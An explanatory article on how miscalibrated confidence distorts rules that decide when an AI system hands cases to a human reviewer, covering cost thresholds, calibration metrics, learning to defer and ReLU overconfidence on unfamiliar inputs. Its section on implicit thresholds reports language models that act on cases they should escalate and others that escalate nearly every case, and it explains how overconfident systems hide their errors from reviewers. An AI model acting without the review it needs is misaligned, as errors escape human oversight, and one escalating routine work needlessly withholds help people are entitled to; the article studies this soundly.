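# Miscalibrated confidence in AI handoff to humans

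## How a confidence-based handoff rule works

Many AI systems handle most cases alone and pass the rest to a person. For example, a content filter removes obvious violations and leaves doubtful posts to moderators. A handoff rule determines which cases the system passes on. Researchers also call this deferral, escalation, abstention or rejection. Many handoff rules use confidence, which is the system's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that its answer or action is right. If the estimate is too high, the system acts on a case it should have handed off, and the person who could have caught the mistake never sees it.

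In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a typical handoff loop on 750 clinical audits. An AI agent, meaning a language model that uses tools over several steps, receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent looks up the evidence, applies the clinical standard, and returns a verdict with a percentage for its confidence. Under the handoff rule, the verdict stands if that percentage is at or above a threshold, and otherwise the case goes to a reviewer, here a clinician, who decides. This rule runs once, after the agent has finished, but a handoff rule can also run before each step. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out that an agent implicitly chooses not to ask a human whenever it makes a tool call or commits a change.

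### Setting the threshold

Suppose a wrong action costs c_w, a review costs c_r, and a right action costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_w, because the cost c_w arises only when the answer is wrong. Handing off costs c_r whatever p is. So acting is cheaper when

(1 − p)·c_w < c_r

and, after dividing by c_w and rearranging, when

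p > 1 − c_r/c_w.

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a wrong action costs 20 and a review costs 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. At a confidence of 0.97, acting has an expected cost of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the cost of a review, so the system acts. At 0.90, the expected cost is 0.10 × 20 = 2, so the system hands the case off. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.75 when an error costs four times as much as a review and 0.99 when it costs a hundred times as much.

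This simple version assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs with probability e, a handoff costs c_r + e·c_w, and the threshold drops to 1 − e − c_r/c_w. In the example, a 3% error rate lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.92.

The rule comes from work on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for a recogniser that may reject a case instead of classifying it, and derived the general relation between its error rate and its rejection rate. For a question with two possible answers, Chow's rule has two cut-offs. With a cost ratio c_r/c_w of 0.05, the system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.95, answers no if it is below 0.05, and rejects everything in between. The rule doesn't require the exact probability, only where it falls relative to the cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based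 on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a cost ratio of 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. An error in the confidence therefore changes the decision only if it moves the probability across a cut-off.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Often nobody can say what an error costs, or, in an example from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), what it costs when a car's autopilot disengages. Selective prediction replaces these costs with a target error rate. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles itself, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv take a trained network, sort labelled cases by its confidence, and search for the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping a statistical upper bound on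 the selective risk below the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with about 93.5% accuracy met a 1% error target while answering for more than 78% of the images. The bound holds with 99.9% probability, provided that new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers may prefer to fix the coverage and minimise the risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers this variant alongside Chow's cost-based model and the version with a target error rate.

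Selective prediction doesn't account for the person who receives the rejected cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, which does. In their example, a model detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. A plain confidence threshold would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues prove that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, jointly train a classifier that answers and a rejector that decides who answers. If all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the best rejector hands off a case whenever the expert is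 at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Joint training also lets a classifier of limited capacity concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak. The method requires training data with both the true label and the expert's decision for each case, and a new deployment may not have a record of those decisions.

### Where the confidence comes from

The final layer of a neural network that sorts inputs into classes gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values are positive and sum to 1. For scores of 4, 1 and 0, the powers are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, so the leading class gets 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. The largest value serves as the network's confidence. The formula does not make this value match how often the network is right, even though it looks like a probability.

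Language models apply the same function to tokens, the pieces of text they produce one at a time. A developer can read off the probability of the answer's own token, or use a method called P(True), in which the developer shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token for "true". Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) presents the question with the model's full response, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and divides it by 100.

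Repeated sampling measures confidence without such a self-report. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives the same answer in seven, the agreement is 0.7. An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same input, and disagreement among them lowers the confidence. If five networks give an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the confidence is their average, 0.64. Training several large networks takes a lot of computation, so some developers use Monte Carlo dropout instead, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off. It can be a poor substitute. When Geifman and El-Yaniv let a network answer for 60% of the images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, 10% of the answers were wrong if the images were selected by softmax and more than 20% if they were selected by dropout. A deployed language model is also usually a single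 network, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes proxies for an ensemble of full models, such as ensembles of small add-on modules that share one base model.

Practical limits often determine which confidence signal a system uses. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) notes that many commercial interfaces return no token probabilities, which leaves stated confidence and sampling. Researchers disagree about which signal is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. On 50 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement among samples, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True).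 With so few questions the differences could be chance, but all three figures are low. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence and agreement together ranked answers better on average than either did alone.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. It is well calibrated when it matches how often predictions are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Overconfidence is a calibration failure in which confidence exceeds the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

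A model can be well calibrated but unable to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Model B gives its right answers 0.99 and its wrong answers 0.96. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three wrong answers. Model B always gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but it is far too confident in the wrong ones. With the threshold at 0.95 and the costs from before, both do badly, because Model A hands off all ten questions, including the seven it got right, and Model B hands off none, so its three wrong answers go through.

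| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 7 right answers | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Expected calibration error (ten bins) | 0 | 0.281 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.277 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the rule does at 0.95 | hands off all ten | acts on all ten |
| Total cost | 10 | 60 |

Moving the threshold to 0.97 would fix Model B's handoffs. It would act on the seven right answers and hand off the three wrong ones, at a total cost of 3. No threshold would fix Model A's handoffs, which is why recalibration, which adjusts confidence scores after training, can correct Model B's fault but not Model A's.

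Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The calculation sorts cases into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. With ten equal bins, all of Model B's answers fall into the top bin. Their average confidence is 0.981 and the share right is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.281. Much narrower bins would separate the answers at 0.96 from those at 0.99 and give an ECE of 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.295. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can even change which method appears best. ECE is also an average over the whole confidence range, so it can be small even when the gap at the threshold is large. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest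 gap in any bin.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Model A scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21, and Model B scores (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.96²)/10 = 0.277. The score combines calibration and discrimination, which is convenient for a single ranking but can mislead here. Model A scores better, although only Model B would become useful with a different threshold.

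AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning confidences at random would give 0.5 on average. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration.

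Discrimination can determine how much human work a system needs. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on the clinical audits and found AUROCs between 0.563 and 0.711, with almost no correlation between a system's accuracy and its AUROC (−0.12). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had nearly equal accuracies of 72.5% and 72.8%, but AUROCs of 0.681 and 0.601. The researchers assumed that human reviewers resolve 90% of cases correctly. Under that assumption, Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6% of cases to a human to qualify at an overall reliability of 76%, while GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2%. Coarse confidence scores can also affect the amount of review, because they limit where a threshold can fall. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct confidence values, and no threshold short of reviewing every case met the researchers' selection standard.

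The threshold formula 1 − c_r/c_w applies to p, the true probability that an answer is right, but a deployed system can only compare its confidence with the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the formula gives the unique cost-minimising threshold if confidence equals p. Calibration alone gives a weaker guarantee. Three in a hundred cases at 0.97 confidence do go wrong, as the score implies, so the threshold is the best available to a rule that uses only the confidence score. Guo and colleagues regard even perfect calibration as impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that once the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer provides the best trade-off between errors and rejections.

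## How wrong confidence moves the handoff point

The cost-minimising threshold is τ = 1 − c_r/c_w. When a system's confidence differs from the true probability p, it behaves as if it had a different threshold.

### A constant bias

Suppose the confidence is always too high by the same amount μ, so a case with true probability p gets a score of p + μ. The system hands off the case when

p + μ < τ,

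which is the same as

p < τ − μ.

The effective threshold is therefore τ − μ. An overconfident system (μ above zero) acts on cases between τ − μ and τ that it should have handed off, while an underconfident one (μ below zero) hands off cases it could have handled. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use this step to prove that expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

The loss on a single misplaced case grows with the distance between p and the threshold τ. If the AI acts on a case that belongs with the reviewer, the loss is (1 − p)·c_w − c_r, which simplifies to c_w·(τ − p). If it sends a case to review unnecessarily, the loss is c_w·(p − τ).

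With the earlier costs of 20 for an error and 1 for a handoff, and a reviewer who is always right, τ is 0.95. Suppose the system's answer has a 0.99 chance of being right in 60% of cases, 0.90 in 30%, and 0.70 in 10%. With correct confidence, the system acts on the first group, at an expected cost of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 per case, and hands off the rest at a cost of 1 each. The average cost is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52 per case. The table shows how a constant bias changes this figure.

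| Bias in confidence | Effective threshold | Share of cases acted on | Success rate on those cases | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| +0.06 | 0.89 | 90% | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| +0.26 | 0.69 | 100% | 0.934 | 1.32 |
| −0.05 | 1.00 | 0% | none | 1.00 |

A bias of +0.06 lifts the middle group from 0.90 to 0.96, just over the threshold. Acting on those cases costs 2 each, while reviewing them would have cost 1 each. A bias of +0.26 also lifts the last group over the threshold, and acting on those cases costs 6 each. A bias of −0.05 lowers even the best group to 0.94, so every case goes to review. Smaller biases, from −0.04 to just under +0.05, change no decisions in this example.

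Real cases rarely fall into three distinct groups. If the true probabilities lie evenly between 0.5 and 1, a bias of +0.05 adds 0.05 to the cost per case and a bias of +0.10 adds 0.20. Doubling the bias quadruples the loss because the system misplaces twice as many cases and the average misplaced case is twice as far from the threshold. Overconfidence can also waste more on a single case than underconfidence. An unnecessary review wastes at most 1, the cost of the review, while acting on an answer that is certain to be wrong wastes 19.

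At +0.26 the system costs more than reviewing everything, which costs 1.00 per case. This happens whenever the success rate on the cases it acts on is below τ, and here that rate is 0.934 while τ is 0.95. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes the same failure in medicine, where doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above a cut-off. If a model overestimates risk, doctors treat some patients whose real risk is below the cut-off. Once the average real risk of all treated patients is also below the cut-off, following the model is worse than treating nobody. The danger is greater when the cut-off is higher than the overall rate. Here the overall success rate is 0.934, so a system that acts on everything can't break even.

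Some researchers call a miscalibrated medical model harmful only if it does worse than both treating everyone and treating no one. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, also count a model as harmful if it beats both policies but would do substantially better after correction. The +0.06 row is such a case. Its cost of 0.82 is lower than the cost of reviewing everything or acting on everything, but 58% higher than that of the same system with correct confidence.

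### Why a correct average is not enough

A system whose confidence is right on average can still act on the wrong cases. Suppose every case has a true probability of 0.90, but the system reports 0.96 for half of them and 0.84 for the other half, so its mean confidence is still 0.90. With τ at 0.95, every case should go to the reviewer, at a cost of 1.00 per case. Instead, the system acts on the half it scored 0.96, at a cost of 2.00 per case, which raises the overall average to 1.50.

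The underestimates don't compensate for the overestimates, because the underestimated cases would have gone to review anyway. The threshold selects the overestimates, so among the cases the system acts on, the average confidence is 0.96 but the success rate is 0.90. Decision analysts call a closely related effect the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) attributes it to Smith and Winkler (2006), who showed that when people choose among options by their estimated value, the estimates for the chosen options are too high on average.

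Calibration at each score would prevent this. If only 90% of the answers with a score of 0.96 are right, a calibrated system would report 0.90 for them and hand them off. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy, as a calibration check with a single bin does, would miss the problem.

### Errors of scale and errors of ranking

Some errors in confidence are easy to repair once someone has found them. Under the bias of +0.06, the best group's score is capped at 1.00 and the middle group scores 0.96. Raising the threshold to 0.97 restores the right decisions and brings the cost back to 0.52. Subtracting 0.06 from every score below 1 would do the same.

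In this example, errors that go both ways cost more than a constant bias of the same size. In each of the three groups, half the cases now score 0.06 too high and half score 0.06 too low, with scores still capped at 1. Average confidence is 0.919, slightly below the real success rate of 0.934, so the system looks a little cautious. It acts on half of the best group and half of the middle group, at a cost of 0.91 per case. With a threshold of 0.93, the system would also act on the rest of the best group, and the cost would fall to 0.67. No other threshold does better, because some cases with a true probability of 0.90 now score 0.96, while some with 0.99 score only 0.93.

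The constant bias makes the scores wrong but leaves the cases in the right order, while the mixed errors change the order. A monotone correction, which never reverses the order of two scores, can fix the constant bias but can't restore the right order. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves a version of this for choosing the best of several candidate answers, where any strictly increasing adjustment leaves the same candidate on top, apart from ties.

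Severe overconfidence can distort the ranking of confidence scores as well as their scale, even when the bias is constant, because scores are capped at 1.00. At a bias of +0.26, the best and middle groups both reach that cap, so no threshold can separate them, and the lowest achievable cost is 0.82.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real systems fall short of a perfect ranking. A classifier with 70% accuracy and a perfect ranking could answer 70% of cases without a mistake. If it had to answer 80%, its accuracy on those cases would be 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. Ranking error is one source of the gap, along with noise in the cases and the limits of the model.

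They trained three image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared several confidence scores. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one number before the softmax, improved calibration for every classifier but left the gap largely unchanged. With more than two classes, this scaling can reorder a few cases, but the effect is small. An ensemble of five networks narrowed the gap the most, because averaging their outputs changes the order of the cases.

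How much a scale error matters therefore depends on how an organisation sets its threshold. If it computes the threshold from costs, a monotone correction, which keeps cases in the same order, changes which ones the system hands off and saves 0.30 per case in the example. If it always sends reviewers the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence, the same correction has no effect because reviewers still receive the same cases.

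*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) shows how a poor confidence ranking affects handoff in fast decision models, which choose from a list of options in a single pass, without reasoning step by step. Bailo gave nine of these models 600 questions about what to do next in the video game Doom, such as attack an enemy, collect an item or open a door. A rule-based program supplied the right answers. Bailo then passed each model's least confident 30% of decisions to a larger reasoning model, which stood in for the human reviewer, and compared the result with passing on a random 30%.

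For the two most accurate models, Kev 9B and Strands Decider, choosing which questions to hand off by confidence did no better than choosing at random. The differences in final accuracy were −0.01 and −0.02, both within the margin of error. These models were right on about 60% of the questions, but their AUROCs were only 0.61 and 0.60. A third model, the base version of Laya, was right on 56% and had an AUROC of 0.89. Handing off the 30% of questions on which it was least confident raised the combined accuracy to 0.75, close to the 0.76 that a perfect selector would have reached. Kev 9B and Strands Decider were also underconfident. A monotone correction could raise their confidence scores to match their accuracy, but their handoffs would still be no better than random.

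Laya's high AUROC came from telling kinds of question apart. Its confidence was high on fights, which it nearly always got right, and low on exits, which it always got wrong. Among questions of the same kind, its confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.52). Telling the kinds apart was enough for useful handoffs because Laya's accuracy varied so much between them. It might not be enough in a job where all the cases are alike.

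The order of the options affected these results. The right answer came first in 41% of the questions. When Bailo shuffled the options, Strands' accuracy fell from 59% to 38%, and Laya's gain over random handoff fell from 0.15 to 0.07. The most accurate models had the least informative confidence only in the fixed order. AUROC was linked to the benefit of handoff in both orders, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across all nine models and both orders.

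### What a stricter threshold requires

Raising the threshold should make the remaining automatic decisions more accurate, but it can make them less accurate if there is an inversion zone. This is a band of confidence, from a up to b, in which answers are right more often than answers at b and above. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that the accuracy of automatic decisions never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no inversion zones.

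In the proof, lowering the threshold from b to a adds the cases in the band to those the system already acts on. The new accuracy is the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by size, so it rises exactly when the system is more accurate on the added cases than on the others. The example with mixed errors has such a band. The system is right on 99% of cases with a score of 0.93 and 96% of those with 0.96 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.93 to 0.96 therefore reduces accuracy on the automatic decisions from 97.2% to 96%.

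The condition holds if every higher-scoring case is at least as likely to be right as every lower-scoring one. The theorem doesn't require quite that much, since small misrankings can average out within a band, and it doesn't require calibration. It also doesn't guarantee that a system will reach a useful accuracy on a useful share of cases. When Doku applied a confidence threshold to 10,000 hospital stays that a model had sorted into care pathways, accuracy rose without interruption from 34.8% with no threshold to 98.6% at a threshold of 0.95, but at that threshold the model decided only 0.9% of the cases.

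Doku also found a case in which the condition failed and a new threshold didn't help. A model learned from earlier film ratings and predicted later ones, with confidence based on how many ratings the user and the film already had. Dropping the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points. Dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, because tastes had changed even for users and films with long records, so higher confidence no longer reliably meant a smaller error. Doku then re-estimated the accuracy at each confidence level on recent ratings and reset the thresholds. With about 15% of predictions dropped, the average error was 1.032 with the new thresholds and 1.028 with the old ones.

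### The thresholds implicit in language models

In the examples so far, someone chose the threshold. A language model that decides for itself when to ask a human has no visible threshold, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to infer one from its behaviour. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models predicted real human decisions from four datasets: whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. They also used a fifth dataset, of ethical dilemmas involving self-driving cars, as a side check.

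Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case, usually with a hint about how predictable such cases are, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It gave a one-sentence explanation and a yes-or-no prediction. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers ran 250 cases per condition, varied the accuracy in the hint, and fitted a line to the escalation rates. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line crosses 50%.

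The baseline prompts didn't specify costs, so no single threshold was correct. Under the formula for τ, a threshold is correct when an error costs 1/(1 − threshold) times as much as a review.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio at which it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
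| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even for perfectly predictable cases. GPT-5-mini acts as if one error were about as bad as two reviews, and the smaller GPT-5-nano as if one error were as bad as eleven. Model size doesn't predict which model in a pair is more cautious, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one. The paper's introduction reverses the terms by linking a lower threshold with a preference for escalating. Its later sections define the threshold so that a model with a low one acts more often, and the table follows that definition.

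The researchers estimated each model's confidence from how often it escalated without the hint. If a model escalated 40% of these cases, and its fitted line reached 40% at a stated accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Four models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Mixtral 8x7B, were overconfident in 75–92% of conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most conditions.

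GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80% and its real accuracy 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An organisation that checked only the average would think the model was well calibrated and deploy it, and it would then hand off too many loan cases and too few comments.

Confidence and threshold also varied independently. Mixtral's estimated accuracy was the highest, at 97%, but it escalated most cases because its threshold for acting was even higher. From a calibration test alone, one would have concluded that it was likely to act too often.

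These self-estimates are indirect because the method assumes that a model responds to its own estimate of its accuracy exactly as it responds to a percentage in the prompt. But the model may also escalate because the hint is missing or because the subject seems sensitive. Results on the ethical dilemmas suggest that such factors matter, since Mixtral's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 39.5% without the hint, while its escalation rate hardly moved, from 96.5% to 93.5%. Several models' escalation rates also went up and down as the stated accuracy rose, so one rate could correspond to more than one accuracy.

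The researchers then tried to correct the models' decisions by telling them that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the correct threshold for answering at 75% confidence. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without this information and 63.9% with it. Letting the model reason at length before answering made no difference on its own, but combining it with the cost information raised the figure to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, the same combination raised it from 64.7% to 87.1%.

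Fine-tuning (further training on example answers) worked better. Qwen3.5-9B learned to copy the accuracy from the hint, compute the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeded 1. It then made the right decision every time on three of the datasets, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. On the hotel bookings it made one error, in a case where the two options had the same cost.

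Without the hint, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but made up the accuracy figure, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. At extreme cost ratios, a made-up figure of 80% is often good enough. The threshold is 50% if an error costs twice as much as a review and 98% if it costs fifty times as much, so most plausible accuracies lead to the same decision as 80% does. But at a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, and the model was right in only 48–68% of cases. Training had taught it to weigh the costs but not how likely it was to be right, and in most deployments nobody can supply that number.

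### Why the failure stays hidden

An overconfident system produces little evidence of its overconfidence because nobody reviews the cases above the threshold. In the first example, the system gets 66 of 1,000 cases wrong. With correct confidence, reviewers see 400 cases and catch 60 errors, so 6 get through. With a bias of +0.06, they see only 100 cases and catch 30 errors, so 36 get through. Unreviewed errors have risen sixfold, but a manager sees a review workload that has fallen by three quarters. At +0.26, reviewers see no cases and all 66 errors get through. Complaints or later events may expose some of these errors, but often late and rarely all of them.

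Underconfidence is easier to discover than overconfidence. When a system hands off too much, people review many cases in which its answers were right, and its developers can use those cases to raise its confidence. They have no such record of the cases an overconfident system should have handed off, because the system didn't send them for review.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studied this asymmetry in simulated streams of 100,000 questions. Small Qwen models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers was the model's confidence. The handoff rule had to learn how accurate the model was at each confidence level, but it received the right answer only for questions it sent to an expert.

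One version of the rule relied on the success rate observed so far at each level. In a simplified case, suppose answers at some level are right 60% of the time and the threshold is 75%, so all of them should go to the expert. If the first answer the expert checks is right, the observed rate is 100%, and the rule stops handing off questions at that level. The expert then checks no more answers there, so the estimate can't be corrected. The chance of this happening on the first question alone is 60%.

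In the simulations, this kind of luck made a large difference. On a set of mathematics problems, the same rule with the same model had between 11 and 10,658 more units of loss than a rule given the true accuracies, depending on which of the 100 runs was measured. A wrong answer counted as one unit. Runs with fewer handoffs had higher losses in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Saketos and colleagues avoided this problem by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which rises only as reviewed cases accumulate. The rule therefore keeps sending questions to the expert until there is good evidence that it can stop.

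They also tested a rule that never learned and took the agreement score as the probability of being right. This rule was often competitive on the mathematics sets, where agreement was a fair guide to accuracy. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the two Qwen3 models were right only 79% and 68% of the time when all 20 answers agreed, and the rule's extra cost was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning rule. Running the rule could not have revealed the problem, because it ignored the experts' answers and got none for the questions on which the model's answers agreed. Fraud departments have the same gap in their records, because past decisions affect which outcomes they observe. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) uses randomised audits to fill it.

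## High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A threshold works as intended only while new cases resemble those used to check the system's confidence. But hospitals start using images from new scanners, and customers ask about products launched after the model was trained. These are out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the data used to train the model or check its confidence. Ideally, the system would report lower confidence on these inputs and hand more of them to humans.

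A model's confidence often falls too little on unfamiliar inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf trained a network to sort photographs into the ten animal and vehicle classes of CIFAR-10, then gave it pictures of house numbers. Its average confidence was 0.80, although none of its ten possible answers could be right. The researchers also proved that, for a common type of network, confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction.

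### Why confidence rises far from the data

The proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, and the whole network reduces to one linear formula:

f(x) = Vx + a.

Here x is the list of input numbers, f(x) is the list of class scores, and V has one row of weights for each class. Inputs that share an on-off pattern form a region with flat sides. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many regions.

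Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves the point αx outwards along a ray. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the ray can't leave a region and later return. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the score of class k at αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for that class. Let m be the class with the largest v·x. Its lead over class k is

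α(v_m − v_k)·x + (a_m − a_k).

The second term is fixed and the first grows in proportion to α, so the lead grows without limit. The softmax confidence in class m is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead)), where the sum is over the other classes. Every term in that sum shrinks towards 0, so the confidence tends to 1. The winning class depends only on the slopes in the outermost region, where there may be no training data to check those slopes against.

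The theorem has three main conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear. This covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, average or max pooling, and a linear output layer.
- No region's V may have two identical rows, because two classes with the same slopes keep a constant gap. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.
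- The input must be free to grow without limit. Even then, the result holds for "almost any" direction, because two classes can tie for the largest v·x in a negligible set of directions.

A network with one input and one ReLU shows the effect. Class A always scores 0, and class B scores 2·ReLU(x) − 1, so for positive x the score gap is 2x − 1. All the training inputs lie between 0 and 2. The last column of the table shows the results of temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.

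| Input x | Score gap | Confidence in B | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.818 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 19 | above 0.99999 | above 0.999 |

With a handoff threshold of 0.95, this system hands off every input below about 1.97 and acts on every input above it, so it sends almost all the familiar cases to the reviewer and keeps all the unfamiliar ones on the right. A temperature of 2 moves the cut-off to about 3.44, and a higher temperature would move it further, but the system still acts on every input above the cut-off. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option can detect these inputs.

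The condition on V fails on the left side of the example, where x is negative. The ReLU is off there, so both classes have a slope of zero and the confidence in A stays at 0.731 however negative x becomes.

Some other kinds of classifier become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. For an input far from all the examples, every score is close to 0, so the confidence in each of K classes approaches 1/K. A handoff rule would then send the case to a person.

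Confidence can rise even when only part of the input grows. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to a network that predicts a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a time. If the scan stays fixed, the network acts as a smaller ReLU network whose only input is time, so confidence rises as the forecast reaches further ahead. The paper reports that predictions can reach their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observed time points.

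Combining several networks doesn't necessarily help either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several other uncertainty measures, including some computed from sets of ReLU networks, also approach fixed values as inputs move far from the training data.

### What the theorem leaves open

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem doesn't directly apply. To test how much this limit protects an image classifier, Hein and colleagues brightened images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the brightened images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the researchers clipped them back into it. The digit network still had more than 95% confidence on 98.7% of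 the clipped images, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

The theorem applies even less directly to language models. They read tokens from a fixed list, so their input can't be multiplied by ten. Many also use smooth units such as GELU in place of ReLU, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that the theorem doesn't automatically extend to these. The output of the GELU network measured in the paper grew without limit on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

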